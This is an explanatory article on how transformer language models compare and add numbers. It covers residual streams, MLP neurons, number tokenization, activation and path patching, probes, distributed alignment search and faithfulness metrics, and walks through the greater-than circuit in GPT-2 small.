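# How transformers compare and add numbers: circuits and the role of MLP layers

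## What a transformer is made of and what a circuit is

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Given the words "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. These endings make sense because a war cannot end before it starts, but nobody programmed a rule about years into GPT-2. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) investigates how the model arrives at them. The paper is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a trained network's internal arithmetic as an algorithm a person can follow.

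Researchers have since analysed how models perform other comparisons and addition, in networks ranging from toy models to ones with tens of billions of parameters. Many of these studies find a similar division of labour, in which components called attention heads bring the numbers together and feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), compare or add them. Understanding this claim requires knowing how the parts of a transformer connect, which is mostly by adding vectors.

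### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each an integer ID. Each ID selects a list of numbers from an embedding table, and this list is the vector the network starts from (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). GPT-2 cuts the war sentence into twelve tokens, two of which, "17" and "32", make up the year 1732.

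From there on, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It holds 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent open model. The network is a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer contains several attention heads followed by one MLP. Every head and every MLP takes the stream as input, computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the stream. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$:

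$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Head}_i^{l,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{l}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it.

After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the vector at the final position $n$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, one score per candidate next token. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities. Unrolling the layer-by-layer updates gives the final vector as a single sum:

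$$x_n^{L} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{l,h} \mathrm{Head}_n^{l,h} + \sum_{l} \mathrm{MLP}_n^{l}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}_t = x_n^{L} \cdot u_t$$

GPT-2 small's final vector is the sum of 157 vectors, ignoring constant bias terms: the embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so every component contributes separately to every logit. The dot product of an MLP's output with $u_{33} - u_{31}$ measures how far that MLP favours "33" over "31".

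This decomposition needs two qualifications. First, transformers rescale the stream before each head, each MLP and the unembedding. This step is called layer normalisation, and the scale depends on the whole vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that the step becomes a linear map plus a constant if one treats the scale as fixed. The decomposition then still holds, although changing one component actually shifts the scale for all the others. Second, the sum counts only what each component adds directly to the logits. If an early head matters because it changes the input of a later MLP, its influence appears in the MLP's term.

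### Attention heads

A head working at position $i$ assigns a weight $a_{ij}$ to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions:

$$\mathrm{Head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128. The weights are positive and sum to one. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, meaning which positions get large weights, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them and in what form. In the war sentence, if a head at the final "17" puts nearly all its weight on the "32" token, it adds a transformed copy of that token's vector to the stream at its own position. Elhage and colleagues consider moving information in this way to be the basic function of heads.

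If the attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is linear in the vectors it draws on. The contributions from different earlier tokens add up, and none changes the effect of another. But the attention weights are a nonlinear function of the residual stream, so heads can do some computation through where they attend.

### MLPs and their neurons

An MLP takes the vector at one position, after the heads of its layer have added theirs, and transforms it without any input from other positions. In models of GPT-2's type the formula is

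$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u^{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad n_u = g\!\left(x \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}}\right)$$

where each $u$ is a neuron. The dot product with the input vector $w_u^{\mathrm{in}}$ measures how strongly $x$ points in one particular direction. A nonlinear function $g$ turns the result into the neuron's activation $n_u$. The simplest choice of $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 has a smoother relative of it. Training fixes the output vector $w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$, so all a neuron can do on a given input is add more or less of that one vector. There are a great many neurons to do it: the hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

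In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a still-used interpretation of this formula, in which the input vectors act as keys that detect patterns and the output vectors act as values that favour certain next tokens. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and gave annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 13 was most active on text that broke off inside a time range, such as a sentence about tornadoes ending "between 3 pm and 7".

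The same experiments show that a layer's output usually combines the contributions of many neurons, so it is too simple to describe the layer as a "memory" that looks up a stored answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. At every layer, in at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer's summed output favoured most was not the top token of any single neuron in it. Many neurons may well compute a comparison or a sum together, without any one of them computing it alone.

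Most recent open models have a gated version of the MLP called SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces it to a 2020 proposal by Noam Shazeer and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built with it. Each neuron now has two input vectors, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give its activation as

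$$n_u = \mathrm{Swish}\!\left(x \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{gate}}\right)\left(x \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Swish is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$, so the first factor acts as a gate on the second. If the gate's dot product is 4 and the other is −3, the activation is about −12, and the neuron subtracts about 12 times its output vector from the stream. A ReLU neuron cannot do this. It also cannot multiply two measurements of the stream in one step, as a gated neuron roughly does when its gate is open. The MLP's output is still a sum over neurons of activation times fixed output vector, so we can analyze a gated MLP neuron by neuron, just like a plain one.

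### Why the numbers have to meet first

Each of these MLP formulas involves only one position. In the war sentence, the "32" is at position eight, and the model makes its prediction from position twelve. MLPs at position eight can transform the "32", but they add their output only to the stream at position eight. The stream at position twelve begins with the embedding of "17", and no MLP there can use the start year to favour 33 over 31 until a head has added a vector derived from the "32". In GPT-2 small, heads bring the start year to the last position, and MLPs in the later layers then favour the years above it.

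Attention heads only look backwards, so when a prompt contains both numbers, the earliest position where the model can combine them is that of the second number. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct combines them at that position when it picks the larger of two numbers. A single head in layer 14 copies the first number to the second number's position, and neurons in the next two MLPs compare them.

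The architecture lets an MLP combine two numbers only after attention has moved one of them. Experiments on the particular model are needed to show whether the MLP is what then combines them.

### What a circuit is

Since each component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the whole computation forms a graph. The nodes are the embeddings, the heads, the MLPs and the logits, and an edge runs from each component to every later one whose input includes its output. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna and colleagues require the subgraph to be minimal and sufficient to perform the task.

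The meaning of "circuit" has changed. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that a circuit's nodes were originally features, which are human-interpretable properties of the input that the network encodes in its activations. Later work mostly used heads and MLPs as the nodes, because a transformer is already divided into them.

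One example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and is given a passage that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mr D". At "urs", one attention head adds to the residual stream the information that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer attends to "urs" and raises the logit of "urs" as the next token. The circuit consists of these two heads and the connection between them, with no MLP.

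Elhage and colleagues discovered this circuit in a model without MLPs. They had left MLPs out partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of the work. The omission matters little for copying a name, but it could matter a lot for arithmetic, because a search can only return nodes that were in the graph at the start. Node size also matters, because a circuit whose nodes are whole MLPs can show that the MLP in layer 9 takes part in a comparison, but explaining how it compares requires looking at its neurons.

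A proposed circuit is a hypothesis about the model. Researchers test it by patching, which means replacing activations with those from another input and checking whether the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

### How a number reaches the model

The tokenizer determines what counts as one input and what counts as one answer. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. The resulting vocabulary covers numbers haphazardly. Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3 has a token for 710 but none for 711.

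GPT-2 has the same problem. The string "1700" is common enough to be a single token, so the separate tokens "17" and "00" never appear in sequence in ordinary text. If GPT-2 gave "00" a low probability after "17", the cause might be the tokenizer rather than arithmetic. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded from their year experiment every year that GPT-2 encodes as one token.

Later developers set rules for splitting numbers into tokens. PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen family give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Longer numbers must then be split. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7". Token counts for two Claude models, measured in September 2026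 for *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), increase at the first, fourth and seventh digit and so on, which fits the same grouping. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes grouping from the right, so 1234567 becomes "1", "234" and "567", and each token, counting from the right, always covers the same place values.

Numbers can be harder or easier to add depending on whether they are cut into three-digit pieces from the right or from the left. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, cutting from the right splits the numbers into 8, 302, 080 and 3, 529, 456, and the answer into 11, 831, 536. Each piece of the answer is the sum of the two pieces in the same position. When the cutting starts from the left, the numbers begin with 830 and 352, which add up to 1182, but the answer begins with 118, and the later pieces don't match their sums either.

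Singh and Strouse forced the right-hand grouping by putting commas into the prompt, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of this size from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well as commas, and separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, so neither the familiarity of commas nor the extra tokens explains the gain. With the default grouping, accuracy fell to 8.25% on problems whose answer had more digits than either number being added. GPT-4's accuracy rose less, from 84.4% to 98.9%, so a stronger model can partly make up for awkward tokens.

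Whether a model reads numbers whole or as single digits changes what it has to produce. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "347 + 231 =". Llama 3 receives 347 and 231 as one token each and has to output "578" in a single forward pass, which is one run through all the layers. Gemma 2 receives six separate digits and has to output only "5" in that pass. It can leave the 7 and the 8 for later passes.

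The models' internals reflect this. When Gemma 2 9B was about to produce the first digit, the group found a large set of neurons sensitive to the hundreds digits, a set for the tens that shrank in later layers, and none for the units. The tens can still change the first digit. In 347 + 285, for example, a carry from the tens turns the leading 5 into a 6. The group suggests that the smaller set may check for such carries, though none of the sums used to find these neurons had one.

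Single-digit tokens also make more work on the input side. If 347 is one token, the model gets the whole number from one lookup. If each digit is a separate token, attention has to bring information about the earlier digits to the position of the last one. The tokenizer also affects which properties of a number a model learns to represent. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. A linear classifier could recover a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10 from the learned embeddings when the model used three-digit tokens, but not when each six-digit number was a single token.

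By these standards, the year task is about as clean as a number task can be. The 32 and the answer are each one token, and GPT-2 has to finish the comparison in a single forward pass.

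## How researchers find which parts do the work

Every head and MLP in GPT-2 small adds something to the residual stream when the model processes the war sentence, but much of what they add doesn't depend on the start year. To find the components that matter for the comparison, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in the start year, copy activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

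### Clean and corrupted prompts

The clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is a copy with the relevant detail changed. Hanna and colleagues corrupted the war sentence by changing 1732 to 1701. On that prompt, a component that raises the logits of all years after the start year also raises those of 02 to 32, which are wrong endings for a war that began in 1732.

Comparing two prompts can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts reveals components that process the person, but not those that make the answer a country, because both answers are countries. Likewise, a comparison with the 1701 prompt cannot show why GPT-2 predicts two digits after the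 final "17".

Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the tokens for similar ones. On a fact-recall task in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper MLP peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because noise may put the layers into states that ordinary text never produces. The sizes of MLP effects are risky to compare between studies that corrupted their prompts differently.

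### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three runs. In the first two, the model processes the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, and the researcher saves the activations. In the third, the researcher reruns one of the prompts but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the other prompt, and every later component recomputes its output from the changed residual stream. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to measure how much of the behaviour is lost.

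The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one, such as "33" minus "31". Zhang and Nanda put it on a fixed scale:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patched run does no better than the corrupted one, and 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean behaviour. Probabilities make a worse scale because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Researchers can detect this by checking the two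 logits separately.

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose one head fetches the first of two numbers, another head fetches the second, and an MLP compares them. If the corrupted prompt changes both numbers, denoising just one head still leaves the MLP with one wrong number, so the answer stays wrong. Noising either head breaks the comparison, so only noising shows that both heads matter.

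Suppose instead that two heads carry the same number and either is enough to produce the answer. Noising one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the number. Denoising either one restores the answer. Real models also have backup heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads copy the right name to the output. Knocking out all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over.

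Even a clear patching result doesn't show what the component does, because a clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of everything computed before it. If denoising one MLP restores the answer, that MLP may have made the comparison itself or passed on a result from an earlier layer.

### A worked example

A model with three components and invented numbers shows how the measurements differ. A head copies the start year to the last position, and two MLPs follow. Let $D$ be the logit of "33" minus the logit of "31". The head's output $h$ is 1 on the clean prompt (1732) and 0 on the corrupted prompt (1701), where 31 and 33 are equally valid. The rest of the model is

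$$m_1 = 2h, \qquad m_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + m_1 - 1), \qquad D = h + m_1 + m_2$$

On the clean prompt, the three outputs are 1, 2 and 2, so $D = 5$. On the corrupted prompt, all three are 0, so $D = 0$.

Noising MLP 1 sets $m_1$ to 0 in the clean run. MLP 2 then computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and $D$ falls from 5 to 1. This drop of 4 is the total effect of MLP 1. It consists of a direct effect of 2, which MLP 1 had added to the logits itself, and an indirect effect of 2, which MLP 2 no longer adds. Denoising MLP 1 sets $m_1$ to 2 in the corrupted run, where $h$ is still 0. MLP 2 then outputs 1, and $D$ rises from 0 to 3.

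| Component | $D$ after noising | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect | $D$ after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| MLP 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MLP 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The head has the largest total effect and the smallest direct effect. The total effects add up to 11, although the difference to explain was only 5, because noising the head also removes everything the MLPs would have computed from its output. Total effects therefore don't measure each component's share of that difference.

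Noising MLP 1 removes 4, but denoising it restores only 3. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two procedures estimate different quantities. They differ by an interaction effect, which here is the extra output MLP 2 produces only when it receives both inputs. The paper's terms come from causal mediation analysis, and the cause here is the change of prompt. In these terms, the total effect is 5, and the full drop of 4 from noising MLP 1 is an indirect effect because it reaches the output through MLP 1.

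### Path patching

An ordinary patch changes the input to every later component, while path patching changes a component's output only along chosen connections. The direct and indirect columns of the table come from path patching. To measure the direct effect of MLP 1, we hold MLP 2 at its clean output of 2 and set $m_1 = 0$ only in the input to the logits, which lowers $D$ to 3. To measure the indirect effect, we set $m_1 = 0$ only in the input to MLP 2. MLP 2's output drops to 0, and $D$ again falls to 3.

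Wang and colleagues introduced the method, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. Their trick is to write the network out in full. A network of two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ with a residual stream computes

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. Researchers can patch a single path by feeding the corrupted prompt into one occurrence of $x$ and the clean prompt into the other three.

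Hanna and colleagues used path patching to study the year task in GPT-2 small. MLP 10 can affect the logits directly or through MLP 11. To measure what the attention heads in layer 10 contribute through MLP 10, they patched both routes at once and left every other route from those heads unchanged.

Papers define a head's "direct effect" differently. When Wang and colleagues measured it, they froze all the other heads but let the MLPs recompute, so a route from the head through an MLP to the logits still counted as direct. In the worked example, the head's direct effect is 5 under their procedure and 1 under the stricter definition, which excludes such routes. The choice matters a great deal for arithmetic because the looser definition counts whatever the MLPs do with the numbers the heads deliver as part of the heads' effect.

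A path-patching result shows that a connection matters on the prompts tested, but not what information it carries. The effect might also change if another part of the circuit changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested for such a change in one pair of heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. They found that changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Because there are far too many paths to test by hand, researchers usually start at the logits and work backwards one component at a time, or use an automated search.

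### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and, depending on the variant, puts something else in its place. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a constant part of the output. If the head in the worked example had produced 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, setting its output to zero would also have removed a constant 10 that is unrelated to the start year. Performance could then drop sharply just because the later layers received an input they never normally get.

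Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps information that is constant across the set and removes information that varies, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over their original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

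Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another specific prompt. If that is the corrupted prompt, this is the same as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it to zero and mean ablation because it can change one property while keeping the others fixed, and because it tends to leave the model in a more ordinary state. All three test whether a component is necessary, so they can all miss a component's importance when backup components compensate for its loss.

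### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

Direct logit attribution needs only one run, whereas patching needs a new run for every component. It splits the logit difference into a contribution from each component, calculated as the dot product of the component's output with $u_{33} - u_{31}$. A component's direct effect is the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. In the worked example, the contributions are 1, 2 and 2, and they equal the direct effects only because all three outputs are zero on the corrupted prompt.

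The logit lens multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply it to the residual stream after some layer to see roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there, or to a single component's output to see which tokens that component makes more or less likely.

The logit lens does not measure indirect effects. The head in the worked example gets a score of 1, although the computation fails without it. A high score for a token also does not always mean that a head is promoting that token as the answer. Hanna and colleagues found that the heads that matter for the year task favour the start year above every other token, even though the start year is never a correct ending. They interpret this as a signal to the later MLPs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, explains that the logit lens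 reads the internal state, while activation patching changes it.

### Probes

A probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe can recover the start year from the residual stream at the last position, the information is present there, but the network may not use it.

Information that a probe can read from a network may have no effect on the network's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. A probe on the first unit recovers $x$ perfectly, but changing that unit does not affect the output because its output weight is zero.

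Something similar can happen in a real model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At the position of the month's name, their probes found the months arranged in a circle in layer after layer. At the last position, interventions show the answer beginning to form by layer 18, but the probes could not reliably find a circle of answer months until layers 22 to 25. The researchers conclude that the mechanism in layer 18 does not rely on that circle of answer months.

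Researchers can follow a probe with an intervention to test whether the model uses the information the probe found. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the numerical sum, then changed the activations so that the probes would read a different number. The model's answer changed to match, but they had to make the change ten times larger, which suggests that the probed directions alone may not fully control the answer. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a property is absent, because the network may represent it in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

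### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

The residual stream at one position holds many pieces of information, and an ordinary patch replaces all of them. An interchange intervention tests the narrower hypothesis that a particular part of an activation plays the role of one variable in an algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, works out what its answer would be if that variable took its value from a different prompt, and then swaps in the corresponding part of the activation from that prompt to see whether the model gives the same answer.

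Suppose the original prompt is "two months after April" and the counterfactual prompt is "six months after October". If part of the activation represents the month in the question, copying that part from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "December", two months after October. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

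The relevant part of an activation can be a direction that combines several neurons, rather than a particular neuron or group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes a logical AND, giving a positive output only if both inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of both. Suppose the network runs on (0, 1), but its first hidden unit is given the value it has on (1, 1). If that unit represented the first input, the output would turn positive, but it is about −0.26. If one undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, every swap has the predicted effect, because the first input is represented by a direction that combines both hidden units.

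Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. In the form that Feucht and colleagues use, the patched activation is

$$h = h_o + R\left(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o\right)$$

Here $h_o$ is the activation on the original prompt and $h_c$ the activation on the counterfactual one. The $k$ columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length one, so $R^{\top}h$ gives an activation's $k$ coordinates along them. The formula replaces those coordinates with the counterfactual ones and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to these directions unchanged. If $k$ is the full width of the residual stream, this is ordinary activation patching. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) likewise describes DAS as patching in a transformed basis. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the patched model gives the answers the hypothesis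 predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed. For addition, Feucht and colleagues tried up to 16 directions.

High accuracy on new prompts shows that the subspace can control the variable, but not that the model has computed the variable there. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with 100% accuracy for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer inspection, it held the identities of the two words but not yet the relation between them. A subspace for "the first number is larger" might likewise store only the two numbers.

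A low accuracy is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the incoming carry in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model. Swapping the best subspace produced the exact predicted answer in only 1.6% of new cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. The carry may be absent at that layer and position, or the search may have missed it.

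### Does DAS find shortcuts?

The training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer, even one the model doesn't normally use. Take the network with hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and suppose the input is 3 and we patch from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first unit and the second. The hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 · 1 + 3 = 5. This is a perfect success by interchange accuracy, but the third unit, which normally carries the number, still holds 3. The patch worked by using variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second, which is normally always zero.

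Patching a single direction inside an MLP can exaggerate the MLP's role. Makelov and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 hidden neurons but write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. On Wang and colleagues' name task, patching the whole MLP in layer 8 increased the logit difference by 8%, yet patching a single direction found by DAS inside that MLP reduced it by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output shrank this reduction to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test shrank the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model now tends to prefer the wrong name.

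Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated DAS. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the point for their three-unit network, where a different choice of axes turns the "illusory" direction into the faithful one. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a change of axes would have to mix the activations of separate components.

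More recent evidence suggests that DAS readily uses normally inactive pathways if the model has any. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four models, designed to stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt. When they trained DAS on a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, excluding a type designed to be hard to detect. It is less clear how often unmodified models contain such pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the signal. Their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range, so these figures may be too low.

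A more flexible map makes the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) replaces the linear map of DAS with a nonlinear one and reports perfect alignments for most training seeds of a Pythia model. When tested on names that were not in the map's training data, the trained network still aligned perfectly, but a network with random weights did not. A DAS result is most convincing if the map is linear, the test prompts are new, and patching the whole component also has an effect.

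### Faithfulness

Once a study has a list of components and connections, it tests them together. The researchers ablate or patch everything outside the proposed circuit $C$ and measure the average performance $F(C)$ that remains, for example as a logit difference. Faithfulness compares this with the full model's performance:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(\text{full}) - F(\varnothing)}$$

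$F(\varnothing)$ is the performance with everything ablated. In the worked example it is 0, so a circuit of the head and MLP 1 has a faithfulness of 3/5, or 60%, and a circuit of the head and MLP 2 has 20%. Some studies leave out this baseline. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model, whose average logit difference was 3.56, and found a gap of 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

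Averaging over prompts can hide a circuit's errors, because results that are too high on some prompts cancel results that are too low on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore average the size of the error on each prompt. By this stricter measure, the simple induction circuit accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of the heads that continue repeated text in a small attention-only model. Adding routes through more first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%.

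The score also depends on what the circuit leaves out. Some heads consistently lower the logit of the right answer, and omitting them makes an incomplete circuit look better than it is. The whole model is trivially 100% faithful, so a score means little without the size of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. If a model computes the same answer in two parallel ways, a circuit containing only one of them can be 100% faithful and still miss half of the mechanism.

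## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Before 2023, researchers had reverse-engineered small transformers trained only on modular addition, and others had measured how well pretrained language models handle numbers. Hanna and colleagues studied how a model trained on ordinary text arrives at a numerical answer. They worked in a research programme at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and presented their results at NeurIPS 2023. Their circuit has since become a standard test case for new methods, partly because it depends heavily on MLPs, unlike most circuits known at the time.

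### The year-span task

Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". The noun is one of 120 that can have a duration, such as "dynasty", "pilgrimage" and "marriage". The century XX runs from 11 to 17. The start year YY runs from 02 to 98, so every prompt has at least one right and one wrong two-digit ending.

On every prompt, GPT-2 small's most likely next token was a year greater than the start year, as were 98.6% of its top five tokens. It can also do this without the century in the prompt. When Hanna and colleagues removed the final "17", 94% of the probability on the model's top 100 tokens still went to valid continuations.

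The probabilities jump just after the start year and fall off again 15 to 20 years later, probably because wars and dynasties in the training text tend to last about that long. GPT-2's output therefore combines a comparison with a guess about duration, and the study needed measures that pick out the comparison. If $Y$ is the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ the probability of the two-digit ending $y$, the two measures are

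$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>Y} p_y - \sum_{y\le Y} p_y, \qquad \text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{Y+1} - p_{Y-1}$$

The probability difference ranges from −100% to 100%. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points. Since the total probabilities of possible and impossible years can't add up to more than 100%, GPT-2 gave impossible years at most about 9% on average.

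Cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The researchers use it to check whether GPT-2's abrupt jump in probability at the start year survives when they disable parts of the model. It does not measure correctness, since a model that spread all its probability evenly over the 67 years from 33 to 99 would have a perfect probability difference for the 1732 prompt but a sharpness of only 1.5%.

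The corrupted prompts all have "01" as the start year, like the 1701 example earlier. The heads that attend to the start year do so less when it is 01, so a patch from a 01 prompt weakens the signal as well as changing the year.

### Searching backwards from the logits

GPT-2 small's layers are numbered from 0, so MLP 11 is the last component before the logits, and "head 9.1" means head 1 in layer 9. Hanna and colleagues used path patching on 490 prompts, working backwards from the logits. They first patched only the direct path to the logits from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time, at the last position. They could ignore the embedding at that position because the token "17" contains no information about the start year.

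Patching MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 did the most damage, along with head 9.1. Since MLPs can't look at other positions, the next step was to find out where each of these gets the start year from. The answers form a chain:

- MLP 11 relies mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
- MLP 10 relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
- MLP 9 relies on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
- MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

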